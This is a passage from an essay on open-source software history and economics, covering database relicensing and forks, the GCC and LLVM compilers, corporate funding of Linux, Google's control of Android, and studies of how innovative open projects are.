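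PostgreSQL has become one of the most widely used databases. Hellerstein cites a popularity ranking in which it was fourth in 2018, behind Oracle, MySQL and Microsoft's SQL Server, and growing faster than any other database. More than half of the programmers who answered the database question in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had used it, more than had used any other database. In 2026 its developers were maintaining version 18 and preparing version 19. Hellerstein judged that it had features many commercial products lacked but still wasn't particularly fast at transactions, so its popularity doesn't show that it leads technically overall.

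### MySQL and the change of licences

MySQL, which a Swedish company released in 1995, spread faster than PostgreSQL despite being technically less advanced. It was simple, quick and free for most websites, and the company sold separate licences to businesses that did not want the open-source terms. MySQL lacked transactions, which commercial databases had offered for decades, until it incorporated a storage engine from the Finnish company Innobase in about 2001. Sun bought MySQL for about $1 billion in 2008, and Oracle acquired it along with Sun in 2010. Michael Widenius, one of MySQL's founders, had already started a fork called MariaDB.

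Several newer databases also belonged to single companies, which began to restrict their licences when cloud providers sold the software as a service. MongoDB, which stores documents rather than tables, changed its licence in October 2018. The new licence required anyone offering MongoDB as a service to publish the source code of all the software used to run that service, including monitoring and backup tools. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise the licence as open source. Elastic, which makes a search database, adopted similar restrictions in 2021, and Redis, whose database keeps data in memory for speed, followed in March 2024.

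Other companies could keep developing the last open version. Amazon forked Elastic's software as OpenSearch. Within days of the Redis announcement, developers backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle started a fork called Valkey. Elastic offered an open-source licence again in 2024 and Redis did so in 2025, but the licence requires anyone running a modified version as a service to publish the modifications. MongoDB has kept its restrictions.

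A company that owns a project can stop sharing its new work, but it cannot take back what it has already released. Valkey's developers had the complete source code and employers who needed the product, so they could continue development almost at once. PostgreSQL is less exposed to such a decision because no single company owns it.

### How a compiler makes a program faster

A compiler can translate the same source code into many different sets of instructions that give the same results. An optimization is a change that makes the translated program faster or smaller without affecting those results. In an example from *Tree SSA* (Novillo, 2003), a program sets *b* to 19 and *c* to 5, then checks whether *a* is greater than *b* + *c*. The compiler can do the addition in advance and replace it with 24. If it also detects that *a* comes from a function that always returns 0, it can treat the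 check as always failing and delete the code that would run if it passed. The main part of the program shrinks to one line that prints 0, 19 and 5.

Compilers usually work in three stages. The front end converts source code into an intermediate form, the optimizer improves that form, and the back end turns the result into instructions for a particular processor. If all the languages and processors share an intermediate form, supporting *M* languages on *N* processors takes only *M* front ends and *N* back ends, instead of *M* × *N* separate compilers. For six languages and five processors, that is 11 front and back ends instead of 30 compilers.

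Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, also wrote in *LLVM* that an open-source compiler serving several languages and processors has more potential contributors, who all gain from a better optimizer. He thought a proprietary compiler's quality depended on its budget, and gave Intel's as an example of an excellent compiler with a narrow audience.

### GCC and a sixteen-year delay

Richard Stallman tried to avoid writing a compiler from scratch for his GNU project. He asked the author of the Free University Compiler Kit whether GNU could use it, but the author replied that the compiler was not free. He then adapted a compiler from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, but it needed megabytes of working memory and his Unix machine allowed only 64 kilobytes. He wrote a new compiler and released a test version on 22 March 1987, according to the GCC project's history.

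GCC was soon better than most commercial compilers on older types of processor. It did less well on the new RISC chips, which used simpler instructions and relied more on the compiler to put them in a good order. Michael Tiemann, who adapted GCC to Sun's SPARC chip in 1988, found that the programs it compiled ran 20 percent slower than those from Sun's compiler. The following year he reduced the gap to 10 percent by improving the ordering of instructions, and then to 5 percent with similar work on branches, the points where a program chooses between paths. In 1987 he had also written what he called the first C++ compiler to produce processor instructions directly. By 1990 it was falling behind as the language grew more complicated and he spent his time on Cygnus, his company selling support for free software.

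A technique called static single assignment (SSA) took far longer to reach GCC. Programs often give the same variable several values, so a compiler has to work out which value applies at each point. In SSA form, every assignment creates a new version of the variable. If a program sets *b* to 19 and sometimes adds 1, the compiler calls the original value *b*₁ and the increased value *b*₂. Where the two paths meet again it defines

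*b*₃ = φ(*b*₁, *b*₂),

which means that *b*₃ takes the value from whichever path the program followed. Each use of a variable then leads back to exactly one definition, which makes optimizations like Novillo's much easier to carry out.

*An Efficient Method of Computing Static Single Assignment Form* (Cytron, Ferrante and colleagues, 1988) showed how to convert programs into static single assignment (SSA) form efficiently. Four of the five researchers worked at IBM Research and the other at Brown University. More than 16 years later, GCC 4.0 introduced a new optimizer based on SSA (Mitchell, *GCC 4.0.0 has been released*, 2005). GCC was not that far behind any competing product, because other companies also needed time to turn the research into working compilers. But GCC's developers knew they were late. In a 2004 talk, *Using GCC as a Research Compiler*, Novillo described the recent changes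 as "dragging GCC kicking and screaming into the 90s".

The algorithm was public, so secrecy does not explain the delay. GCC did most of its optimization on a representation close to processor instructions, which had lost much of the useful information about arrays and data types. Its earlier representation had that information but differed between languages. Novillo and his collaborators had to create a common form for all the languages, then a simpler one, adapted from a McGill University compiler, for the optimizer. Novillo, an engineer at Red Hat, had started the project alone as a hobby.

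GCC's developers deliberately used well-known published methods for the new optimizer, partly so that compiler researchers unfamiliar with GCC could contribute. The optimizer shows that an open project can replace a central part of its architecture, but that this may take a long time even when the project knows what to build.

Organisational problems slowed GCC as well. By 1997 its official maintainers, who put stability first, had left a large backlog of tested improvements unmerged, and developers were keeping their own incompatible versions. They announced a joint fork called EGCS, complaining that it was "almost as if we each had a proprietary compiler". The open licence let the frustrated contributors keep using the code, and they replaced the old management when the GNU Project adopted EGCS as the official GCC in April 1999.

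### LLVM leaves the university

Lattner began LLVM in December 2000 as a graduate student of Vikram Adve at the University of Illinois. According to Russell's *Lessons from LLVM* (2021), the project grew out of an attempt to overcome shortcomings in the system that runs Java programs. The first public release came in October 2003, under a licence that let companies use the code in closed products.

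The three-stage compiler design was already standard, and LLVM took static single assignment (SSA) from published research. Lattner's main contribution was to separate the stages more completely. LLVM's intermediate form is a small, precisely defined programming language that contains everything the optimizer needs. GCC's later stages still relied on the front end's data, so anyone who added a language had to understand several parts of the compiler. LLVM is also a set of libraries that other programs can use separately. An image-processing program, for example, can include only the optimizations that suit it, which was not realistic with GCC.

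Apple hired Lattner in 2005. That November, in *LLVM/GCC Integration Proposal*, he offered to connect LLVM to GCC as an alternative optimizer and back end. He thought LLVM's developers would agree to transfer their copyright to the Free Software Foundation. He reported that speed was comparable to GCC's on Apple's PowerPC computers, but LLVM still could not produce the information programmers need for debugging, and Apple was paying for work to add it.

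In a message quoted in *Thoughts on LLVM and LTO* (2005), Novillo wrote that LLVM seemed to involve starting from scratch, which GCC's developers lacked the resources to do. Another developer replied that LLVM was no more revolutionary than the new optimizer they had just finished. GCC continued with its own design, and LLVM developed separately. Apple started Clang, an LLVM front end for C and related languages, and eventually replaced GCC with Clang and LLVM in its own programming tools.

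By 2021, GCC and Clang were close competitors. *LLVM Clang 12 Leading Over GCC 11 Compiler Performance On Intel Xeon* (Larabel, 2021) found Clang ahead on a new Intel server but reported that the two had never been closer overall. Competition from a well-funded open rival may have helped GCC's users.

### Intel and IBM adopt the shared compiler

IBM first used parts of Clang to keep up with new versions of C and C++, then announced in February 2020 that it would move its own compilers entirely to LLVM. HPCwire's *IBM C/C++ and Fortran compilers to adopt LLVM open source infrastructure* (2020) lists faster support for new language features and easier development across different machines among the reasons. IBM released the new compilers for its AIX operating system in September 2021 and for Linux on its Power processors in July 2022, according to Zhang's *IBM completed LLVM adoption for C/C++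 and Fortran Linux compilers* (2022).

Intel (2021) announced in August that its C and C++ compilers had also finished moving to LLVM, a project it had contributed to for a decade. It said that using Clang let it share the work of supporting new C++ standards, and that it wanted to focus its own effort on graphics processors and other new hardware. Intel planned to remove its old C++ compiler from its standard package at the end of 2023, but in April 2026 its engineers were still teaching customers how to switch.

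The companies' own tests suggest that they gave up little performance and often gained some:

| Company | Speed of compiled programs | Time to compile |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2021 | 41 percent ahead of GCC, compared with 18 percent for its old compiler | 14 percent shorter than with its old compiler |
| IBM, 2023 | 30 percent better on average than with its old compiler | 2.12 times as fast as its old compiler |

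Intel's figures imply that the new compiler's programs ran about 19 percent faster than the old one's on that benchmark. The two compilers were equal on a set of scientific computing tests, and the old one was still slightly ahead on one smaller benchmark. *Elevate your development experience with our latest release* (Zhang, 2023) gives IBM's figures, which compare a compiler that IBM was actively improving with one it was replacing, so the improvement may not all be due to LLVM. A customer who had moved from an older version complained in 2025 in a forum thread called *Weak performance of Open XL C/C++ 17 for AIX*.

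Nvidia and Arm had moved major compilers to LLVM years earlier, while Microsoft still develops its own C++ compiler. The companies that switched kept parts of their compilers closed. Intel keeps some optimizations out of the public project because they are too new or apply only to its chips, and it expects its version to outperform ordinary Clang on those chips. IBM still sells licences for its compiler. These companies compete on their own additions and share the rest, which each would otherwise have to maintain alone.

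LLVM is therefore a better precedent than Linux for an industry doing its leading work on open technology. If Intel had stopped improving its private compiler in 2015, the other companies would have lost a strong competitor but could have continued with LLVM, a shared system that had its own researchers and engineers. This was possible because the main ideas came from published research and a graduate student could build a working compiler on a university's computers. The vendors also waited until LLVM was good enough to replace what they had, about twenty years after Lattner started it, when C compilers were a mature technology. Their decision to pool the work is much weaker evidence that companies would do so while still racing to make the first large advances.

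## Company funding and Android, 1998 to 2026

The chip and server companies that share LLVM had already worked this way on Linux. Companies began hiring Linux's developers in large numbers around the time IBM decided it wanted Linux to succeed. Google later built Android on the Linux kernel but kept control of Android.

### IBM and the decline of commercial Unix

Louis Gerstner, IBM's chief executive, approved a Linux strategy just before Christmas 1999. Wilcox's *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001* (2000) reports that a year later he announced IBM would spend that amount on Linux in 2001, on everything from personal computers to mainframes. IT World Canada reported that the company had 1,500 people working on Linux development and marketing.

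Only some of this money went into improving Linux, and the rest paid for developing and marketing IBM products that ran on it. Daniel Frye, director of IBM's Linux Technology Center, said in Computerworld's *Will IBM Linux budget partially eclipse Sun* that the company had no interest in a Linux distribution (a packaged version of the system) of its own. Another IBM executive hoped to "wrap" the company's services, middleware and servers around Linux applications (Webster, 2001, *Australian IT*). IBM later promised a second $1 billion, this time to adapt Linux to servers with its own Power processors, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *IBM Invests $1 Billion in Linux*.

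IBM and other Unix vendors also gave Linux technology developed for closed systems. In 1999 IBM bought Sequent, whose version of Unix used a technique called read-copy update, which lets many processors read shared data without waiting while another processor changes it. IBM's programmers helped bring the technique to Linux in 2002. Silicon Graphics contributed XFS, a file system for very large disks that it had written for its own Unix. In these cases the companies that were ahead gave Linux their designs, and in the case of XFS the code as well, whereas Vinod Valloppillil had pictured Linux's developers following the tail-lights of closed products.

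Linux took over much of the market for commercial Unix in the following decade. The blogger peteridah, who trained as an administrator of Sun's Unix machines, recalls that Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard sold Unix together with specialised hardware, certified engineers and support contracts. In the 1990s banks did not consider Linux a serious alternative. By the early 2000s cheap Intel machines running Linux were taking over work from Sun's servers. Sun's annual revenue fell from about $18 billion in 2001 to $11 billion in 2004, partly because the internet companies that had been buying its machines collapsed. Oracle agreed to buy Sun in 2009 for roughly $7.4 billion.

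Sun's Solaris was losing to Linux even though it was still ahead in some respects. In 2005 it introduced DTrace, a tool that lets administrators examine what a running system is doing without stopping it. Sun also developed ZFS, a file system that detects and repairs silently corrupted data. Linux took years to match either of them. Customers evidently cared more about the price of the whole machine and the freedom to change suppliers than about these features.

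Sun published most of the Solaris source code in 2005, but Oracle stopped releasing new code in 2010 and laid off most of the remaining developers in 2017. Linux development kept accelerating without this competitor, which counts against Valloppillil's prediction that open projects would struggle once they had caught up. By then, however, very few Linux developers were volunteers.

### Who writes the kernel

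More than 85 percent of changes to the Linux kernel came from programmers whose employers paid them for the work, according to the 2016 edition of the Linux Foundation's report on kernel development. *Open Source Projects as Incubators of Innovation* (Schrape, 2017) cites this figure against the common view that open-source communities are a radical alternative to industrial production.

The news site LWN publishes similar counts for individual versions of the kernel. Its editor, Jonathan Corbet, sorts changes by the developer's employer and keeps two further categories. "None" means people he knows to be working on their own time, usually because they told him so, and "unknown" means people he has no information about, as Corbet explained in a comment on *2.6.39 development statistics* (2011). Subtracting both from 100 gives a minimum for the paid share:

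| Kernel version | Known to be unpaid | Unknown | Paid, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.23, October 2007 | 9.0% | 19.0% | 72.0% |
| 3.7, December 2012 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 80.8% |
| 6.19, February 2026 | 3.9% | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| 7.0, April 2026 | 4.2% | 11.7% | 84.1% |

The paid share for version 7.0 is between about 84 percent, if none of the unknown developers were paid for the work, and 95.8 percent, if all of them were. The numbers are approximate because, as *Who wrote 2.6.23* points out, patches do not include information about who paid for them. The numbers also give a corrected typo the same weight as a new feature. But volunteers were clearly a minority by 2007, and the paid share has changed little since 2016.

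Many of the volunteers stayed on as paid developers. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel development* reports that unpaid developers' share of the work fell from 11.8 percent in 2014 to 7.7 percent in the 2016 report, because employers want people with kernel experience and hire them quickly.

No single company dominates Linux kernel development. The top five employers by number of changes in version 7.0 were Intel, with 10.8 percent, followed by Google, AMD, Red Hat and Qualcomm, and together they accounted for 37 percent, according to Corbet's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026). Intel, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and need Linux to run well on them. The *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* (Corbet and Kroah-Hartman, 2017) describes the companies involved as "fierce competitors in other areas".

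Companies also gain influence by employing maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept. Meta's staff wrote 2.6 percent of the changes in Linux 6.19, but its maintainers handled 11.8 percent of the changes that maintainers passed on for other people, the largest share of any company (Corbet, *Development statistics for 6.19*, 2026).

AI tools may now be bringing in more outsiders. Version 7.3, released in October 2026, set a record with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, 807 of them new to the kernel, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, estimated that between a third and a half of the networking patches for the next release were low-priority fixes and cleanups that seemed to come from AI, and he described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". If AI makes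 patches much easier to write, paid maintainers will matter even more, because someone still has to check the patches.

Companies mostly support the Linux kernel by paying salaries. The Linux Foundation, the industry body that employs Linus Torvalds, allocated about $8.4 million of its nearly $285 million in total spending to the kernel in 2025, according to Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project*. The foundation estimates that the 100 largest contributors to open-source software invested $3.9 billion between 2018 and 2025 and gained $23.2 billion in benefits. Because the foundation promotes open source, its estimate of the benefits deserves some caution, but it suggests that contributors expect a return.

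### Why companies pay for free software

Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur who had worked at Microsoft, gave the best-known explanation in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*. He argued that companies fund free software to commoditize their complements, meaning to make the other products their customers need cheap. In his account, IBM was becoming a consulting company and wanted cheap business software for its consultants to install. Transmeta, which hired Torvalds, made processors and wanted cheap operating systems to run on them.

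A small example shows how much a company can gain. Suppose a server costs $4,000 to build and sells for $5,000, and the customer must also buy an operating system for $1,000. At this total price of $6,000, the manufacturer sells 10,000 servers a year and earns

10,000 × ($5,000 − $4,000) = $10 million.

Now suppose that every $100 off the total price attracts another 1,000 customers. If the operating system becomes free and the manufacturer still charges $5,000, it sells 20,000 servers and earns $20 million. It does better still by raising its price to $5,500, because it then sells 15,000 servers and earns

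15,000 × ($5,500 − $4,000) = $22.5 million.

The free operating system is worth $12.5 million a year to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could spend $5 million a year on programmers to develop the system, give their work away and still gain $7.5 million. Customers also pay $500 less. The company that used to sell the operating system loses $10 million in revenue.

This only works if the sponsor still has something scarce to sell. If other companies make identical servers, competition will push the price back towards $4,000 and customers will get most of the benefit. Spolsky thought Sun was making the mistake of undercutting the hardware business it lived on. It funded free software, which made operating systems cheap, but it also promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any manufacturer's computer. Sun was therefore helping to make hardware interchangeable as well as software.

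The example also leaves out freeloading. If five manufacturers shared the $12.5 million equally, each would gain $2.5 million, so none would pay the whole $5 million alone. Each would profit from contributing $1 million, but would profit more if the other four paid for everything. Lower prices for complements explain why companies want free software to exist, but not why they help write it instead of waiting for someone else to.

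Henkel (2006), in *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation*, studied companies that adapt Linux for embedded devices, such as video recorders and machine controls. Linux's licence required them to give customers the source code, but only once the product was on sale, by which time the code might have lost much of its value to competitors. Many published it earlier than they had to. In a survey with 134 responses, 69.7 percent agreed that their company published code because other developers fix bugs and share the fixes, and 67.9 percent because others develop the code further and share the results.

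Henkel thinks Spolsky's explanation largely fails here. For device manufacturers the code is part of the product rather than something customers buy alongside it, and for specialised software companies it is the main product. The differences between the companies' needs mattered more. A manufacturer of machine controls might need software that always responds within a fixed time, while a manufacturer of network equipment cares most about networking. Neither can count on someone else to write exactly what it needs, so waiting is a poor strategy. Publishing the code afterward does little harm because few direct competitors want the same thing. Henkel compares this to a jukebox, where each person pays for their own favorite song and everyone in the bar hears it.

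In his mathematical model, two companies need the same two technologies but value them differently. If they share, each develops the technology it needs most and takes the other from its competitor. Both can earn more and even sell better products than if they kept their work secret, because improving one technology makes the other more worth improving. Neither needs a contract to make the other share. But these results hold only if the companies' needs differ enough and they don't compete too strongly.

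Both explanations probably apply to the main Linux kernel. Code for AMD's new graphics hardware made up about a third of the changes, by size, in the first test version of Linux 7.3. AMD writes this code because it sells the chips, which fits Spolsky's account. Few competitors could use the code, as Henkel's account would predict. Improvements to shared parts such as memory management help everyone, and companies with huge numbers of servers can justify paying for them because even a small gain saves a lot of money.

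### Android and the iPhone

Andy Rubin and three colleagues founded Android in 2003, at first to make software for digital cameras. Google bought the company in 2005, reportedly for at least $50 million. Google made most of its money from ads next to search results, and people would soon be searching on phones. If Microsoft or a mobile carrier controlled the phones' software, it could steer users to another search engine. A free operating system would make smartphones cheaper, and Google could put its own search engine on them.

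Android's early design followed the phones of the time, many of which had small keyboards. In a 2006 requirements document, later made public in a lawsuit between Apple and Samsung, Google assumed phones would have physical buttons and said Android would not support touchscreens. Google's developers changed their plans after Apple presented the iPhone in January 2007. The first Android phone, the T-Mobile G1, went on sale in October 2008 with both a touchscreen and a slide-out keyboard. Android gained an on-screen keyboard in April 2009, almost two years after the iPhone went on sale with one. Google's Nexus One gained pinch-to-zoom in its browser and maps in February 2010, three years after Apple demonstrated it.

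Linux saved Google much of the work of building an operating system. It already had memory management, networking and drivers, and chip companies knew how to support it. Google wrote most of the layers above the kernel, including the system that runs apps. It also added its own code to the kernel, for example to keep a phone asleep unless an app had a reason to wake it. Linux developers objected to the design and removed Google's drivers from the main kernel in 2010. Google maintained its own version, as Linux's licence allowed, and about two years later the two sides began merging the code again.

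In November 2007 Google announced Android together with 33 other companies, including phone manufacturers, chip makers and mobile networks. Manufacturers that had struggled to write good smartphone software could get it free and adapt it to their phones. Google released most of its own code under a licence that let them keep their changes private. Competition among manufacturers such as Samsung made the phones cheap.

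### What Google kept closed

A phone needs more than the open part of Android to sell well in most countries. Customers expect Google's app shop, the Play Store, as well as Maps and Gmail. Many apps also rely on Google Play services, a closed program that handles tasks like notifications and location. Google has replaced several of Android's original open apps with closed ones and put less work into the open versions.

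Google used the closed programs to control what manufacturers did with the open code. The European Commission found in 2018 that manufacturers who wanted the Play Store had to install Google's search app and browser too. They also had to promise not to sell phones or tablets running versions of Android that Google had not approved. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, which a court reduced to €4.125 billion in 2022. Amazon made its own version of Android for its tablets, but had to provide a separate app store.

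Android's open source code was worth much less to Huawei outside China without Google's apps. In May 2019, US restrictions stopped Google from supplying those apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the source code to make Android phones, and these sold well in China, where manufacturers already do without Google's services, but its sales elsewhere collapsed. Huawei developed its own replacement, HarmonyOS, and in 2024 introduced a version that no longer runs Android apps.

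Android has been very profitable for Google. In 2016 a lawyer for Oracle, which was suing Google for copying parts of Java's programming interface, told a court that Android had brought in $31 billion in revenue and $22 billion in profit. Google objected to the disclosure but did not dispute that Android was important or that advertising paid for it. Reaching users through another company's phones was also expensive. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to remain the default search engine in the iPhone's browser, according to evidence in a US antitrust case. Without Android, Apple or another company could probably have demanded even more.

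### Development behind closed doors

Outsiders could read Android's code after a release, but they had little say in what Google built. In 2011 Google held back the code for Android 3.0, a version for tablets, because it did not want manufacturers to put unfinished software on phones. It published the code that November, together with the code for the next version.

Google's move to fully private Android development in March 2025 mainly affected components such as Bluetooth, which outsiders could previously watch being developed. In June 2025 Google published Android 16 without the configuration files for its Pixel phones. Developers of independent Android versions had relied on those files and now have to reconstruct much of the information themselves.

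In January 2026 Google announced that it would publish Android's source code only twice a year, in the second and fourth quarters, although it updates its own phones more often. An independent developer may therefore wait months for code that already runs on Pixel phones. Google has also decided to restrict apps installed from outside the Play Store. In August 2025 it announced that, from September 2026, developers in four countries would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps on phones with Google's services. After complaints, it promised experienced users a way to bypass the requirement.

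Anyone may still copy Android's published code, change it and sell the result. But a group that forked Android would start months behind and would need to replace Google's engineers as well as its services. The Valkey developers were in a much stronger position when they forked Redis, because they had its complete source code and the backing of large companies.

### Was Android ever ahead?

Android followed the iPhone in its basic design but was first with several features that Apple adopted later. Google changed Android's design after seeing the iPhone, and the first Android phone, the G1, went on sale 16 months after the first iPhone. The G1 let users pull down a list of notifications from the top of the screen in 2008, and the iPhone gained something very similar in 2011. Android supported keyboards from other developers in 2009, five years before Apple did. Postgres similarly led in data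 types without being a better database for every purpose.

It is harder to judge whether Android became the best phone system, because it runs on everything from very cheap phones to ones that cost more than an iPhone. Apple's phones have had faster processors for most of the time since 2013, but that reflects the chips more than the operating system. Android offers more choice and is easier to customise, while Apple has usually provided updates for longer and more consistently. No single test settles the question as the SPEC results briefly settled which system was the faster web server.

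Android is the most used smartphone operating system. According to Corbet and Kroah-Hartman, Linux ran 82 percent of the world's smartphones in 2017, almost all of them through Android. *Celebrating 35 Years of Linux* (Carter and Hermansen, 2026) puts the current number of Android devices at 4 billion. Android succeeded mostly because it was free, many manufacturers used it and the phones were cheap, none of which required Google to be first.

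Google's money let Android catch up with the iPhone quickly, which volunteers would have found very difficult. Sponsors can therefore remove one of the main obstacles to open software reaching the frontier, and companies that fund open AI models may be able to do the same. But Google paid because an open system protected its search business, and it has published less as its need for outside help has fallen. Intel could not close Linux in the same way, because its competitors pay for much of the work and own the copyright to the code they wrote. Open software with several sponsors is more likely to survive a change in any one company's strategy, but its sponsors may still be satisfied with a system that is cheap and good enough.

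## Studies of how often open projects were original, from 2005

The histories of famous projects cannot show how often open software is original. From 2005, a few researchers tried to measure this across many projects. Klincewicz (2005), in *Innovativeness of open source software projects*, found almost nothing new among 500 projects. Rossi (2009), in *Software innovativeness*, found open products more innovative than closed ones. Benkeltoum (2025), in *The Evaluation of Open Source Software Innovativeness*, criticised both studies and carried out a third. His article is a translation of one first published in French in 2013.

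### Five inventions in 500 projects

Klincewicz studied the 500 most active projects on SourceForge, then the main site for hosting open-source software. They were about 3 percent of the site's active projects but involved 18 percent of its developers. Most registered projects were inactive; Asay (2005), in *Research*, put the share at 81 percent.

The classification depended on whether a project's technology and its market were new. A technology counted as new only if nothing with a comparable function existed before the project launched. It could also be classed as new only to a platform, as when a program does on Linux what others already do on Windows.

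| Category | Technology | Market | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical invention | New | New | 5 | 1.0% |
| Technology change | New | Existing | 4 | 0.8% |
| Platform modification | New to the platform | Existing | 52 | 10.4% |
| Marketing innovation | Existing | New | 3 | 0.6% |
| No innovation | Existing | Existing | 436 | 87.2% |

The five radical inventions attracted more developers, support requests and discussion on average than the projects with nothing new, so programmers were evidently not avoiding original work. *How innovative is open source software?*, a short companion paper by Klincewicz and Miyazaki (2005), attributed the scarcity of original projects to the lack of a way to match new ideas with people who could carry them out. Founders who could not find enough programmers gave up, and nobody recorded what they had been trying to do. The paper proposed "idea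 brokers", who would evaluate and promote ideas as venture capitalists do for new companies, and described this help as more important than money. If this explanation is right, a sample of active projects leaves out many original ones that failed early.

The results also depended on how developers described their own work. In *More about Klincewicz's research*, cubrewer (2007), a forum user who had read the paper, reported that any project with a phrase like "similar to" in its description was classed as non-innovative. This is a quick way to sort 500 projects, but people often explain a new program by comparing it to a familiar one. It also treats a much better version of an existing program as a plain copy. GNU's utilities would have failed this test even though they were more reliable than the commercial Unix programs they replaced. Other developers may have exaggerated how new their projects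 were, so the errors could go in both directions.

### The missing comparison group

A commentary that Webster (2007) excerpted in *open source is not innovative* soon cited the 1 percent figure as evidence that the open-source model "almost never generates breakthrough innovation". The figure also seemed to support the tail-lights argument in the Halloween memorandum. But Klincewicz had not classified any closed products, so nobody could tell whether 1 percent was low.

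Suppose someone applied the same test to 500 closed products and found 25 radical inventions, or 5 percent. Open projects, at 1 percent, would then be a fifth as likely to be radical inventions. If the test found five, the two groups would be equally likely, and if it found one, open projects would be five times as likely.

Even this comparison would be uncertain because the numbers are small. Ten inventions among the closed products would be twice the rate found among the open ones, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time if both groups had the same underlying rate. The closed group would need about 15 inventions to bring that probability below 5 percent.

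Benkeltoum cites an estimate from research on new products in general that about 10 percent of innovations are radical. The comparable figure for SourceForge is 8 percent, or 5 of the 64 projects that were innovative in any way. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but it gives no reason to think that radical innovation was unusually rare in open projects.

It would be hard to compare open and closed software properly. Choosing famous products such as Windows and Oracle's database would mean comparing the best closed software with ordinary open projects. Companies also write a lot of software for their own use and keep it secret because it gives them an advantage, as Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk pointed out in 2011. A test based on descriptions would favor closed software, because few sellers advertise a product as "similar to" a competitor's.

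O'Grady was replying to an analyst at Forrester who had written that open source "never seems to be the innovator" and mainly lowers the price of established technologies. O'Grady thought the licence had little to do with whether software was innovative. He thought people innovate when they have a reason to, and that many successful open programs came from companies that needed to solve their own problems and had no plans to sell the result.

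### Were Linux, Apache and GCC in the sample?

Linux and the Apache web server were almost certainly not among the projects studied. Conklin, Howison and Crowston, in *Collaboration Using OSSmole*, a 2005 paper on collecting data about open projects, cite both as projects whose developers preferred their own tools to the general hosting sites. GCC was very probably missing too, because its developers kept their code and bug reports on the project's own site, gcc.gnu.org.

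Even a project with a page on SourceForge could be missing from a ranking by activity. Howison and Crowston, in *The perils and pitfalls of mining SourceForge*, found that the page for Vim, a widely used text editor, listed three developers, no released files and 0 percent activity. The page only directed visitors to the site where Vim was developed.

Adding Linux, Apache and GCC would hardly have changed the percentages. If all three had counted as radical inventions, the share would have risen from 1 percent to 1.6 percent (8 out of 503). The test would probably have classed Linux and GCC as non-innovative, because Unix and other compilers already existed.

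The omission matters more for what the sample represents. When Howison and Crowston searched SourceForge in 2002 for projects with more than seven developers and more than 100 bug reports, they found 140 among about 52,000. The 500 most active projects in 2005 may therefore have included many small ones that were never trying to compete with a leading company. The share of such projects that are original is weak evidence about who will reach the frontier, because a single project can reach it no matter how many others are copies.

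### Open and closed products from Italian companies

Rossi's study did include closed products. *Assessing Innovation in the Software Sector* (Lorenzi and Rossi, 2008), an earlier conference paper on the same data, explains the method in detail. The data cover 134 programs, 107 proprietary and 27 with open licences, from 70 small and medium-sized Italian companies. Nearly half of the programs were management systems for businesses.

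Three software experts received a short description of each program and a link to its web page. They marked it from 1 (not innovative) to 5 (very innovative) on five questions. Adding the three experts' marks gave a score between 3 and 15 for each question. The median scores were higher for open products on all five:

| Question | Closed products | Open products |
|---|---|---|
| Is it new to the company? | 8 | 10 |
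| Does it meet users' needs better? | 8 | 11 |
| Is it technically new to its market? | 7 | 11 |
| Does it contain original modules? | 8 | 9 |
| Are its algorithms and other technology new compared with all software? | 7 | 10 |

The largest gap, on technical newness, is more than one mark per expert. Four of the five differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The exception is the question about modules, on which the experts often gave a middle mark because the companies' websites had so little information.

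Lorenzi and Rossi call their results "hardly generalizable". They chose the three experts partly for being nearby and affordable. The experts were not told the programs' licences but could look them up on the web pages they used to judge the programs, and those pages were written to attract customers. The comparison of open and closed programs also did not adjust for the kind of product. If the open group had more web applications and the closed group more accounting systems, for example, the experts may have been reacting to that difference.

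Benkeltoum further objected that these were companies' products based on open software, sometimes mixed with closed components. A small company might adapt a large open program for local customers and receive high marks for features that other people had written. He also found the marks suspiciously high, since more than a third of the products counted as new to their market.

Of the three studies, only this one rated open and closed software in the same way. It is modest evidence that small companies that used open licences were at least as inventive as similar companies that did not. It provides very little evidence about volunteers, or about competition with a company as large as Microsoft.

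### Programs written by their users

Benkeltoum studied software that people had written in their spare time. He began with 294 programs, most of them from a list of free software for testing ReactOS, an open operating system meant to run Windows programs. He removed 6 because of their licences and 35 because companies had released them. He searched public sources and exchanged more than 500 emails with founders and other leading developers to find out whether each of the other programs did anything that existing products could not. He found that 55 did and 200 did not, so 22 percent were original by this test.

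An added function could be modest. Some of the 55 were emulators, which let a computer run software made for another machine, such as an old games console. Others were packages, which combine existing programs to make them easier to install. A third group solved a technical problem, as Samba did by letting Linux and Windows computers share files. The most original let people do something new. His examples include BitTorrent, which lets users download a file in pieces from one another. He classed GNU and the Linux kernel as alternatives to existing software, with no added function.

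He then asked 125 experts from 26 countries to rate 25 popular programs, five of each type and five alternatives with no added function... 

A statistical procedure used their answers to assign each program to a type, and 22 of the 25 assignments matched his own. But he had fitted the procedure to those same 25 programs. When each program was left out of the fitting before being assigned, the matches fell to 18.

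The experts' ratings could not confirm the 22 percent figure, because he had deliberately chosen equal numbers of each type. But they suggest that the line between copies and original programs is blurred. On average, 57 percent of the experts agreed that the five alternatives, including the image editor GIMP and the compression program 7-Zip, had solved a previously unsolved technical problem.

### Why the results differ

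Much of the apparent conflict arises because the figures count different things. Klincewicz's 1 percent covers only radical inventions, while Benkeltoum's 22 percent includes any added function. Including platform modifications and the other minor categories raises the SourceForge figure to 12.8 percent. The rest of the gap could easily come from the choice of programs, or from the difference between reading a project's description and asking its founder what was new.

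Leaving out software released by companies has a limited effect on the total. If all 35 of the excluded programs had an added function, the original share would be 90 out of 290, or 31 percent. If none did, it would be 19 percent. The exclusion does limit what the study can show, because it removes well-funded projects similar to Android.

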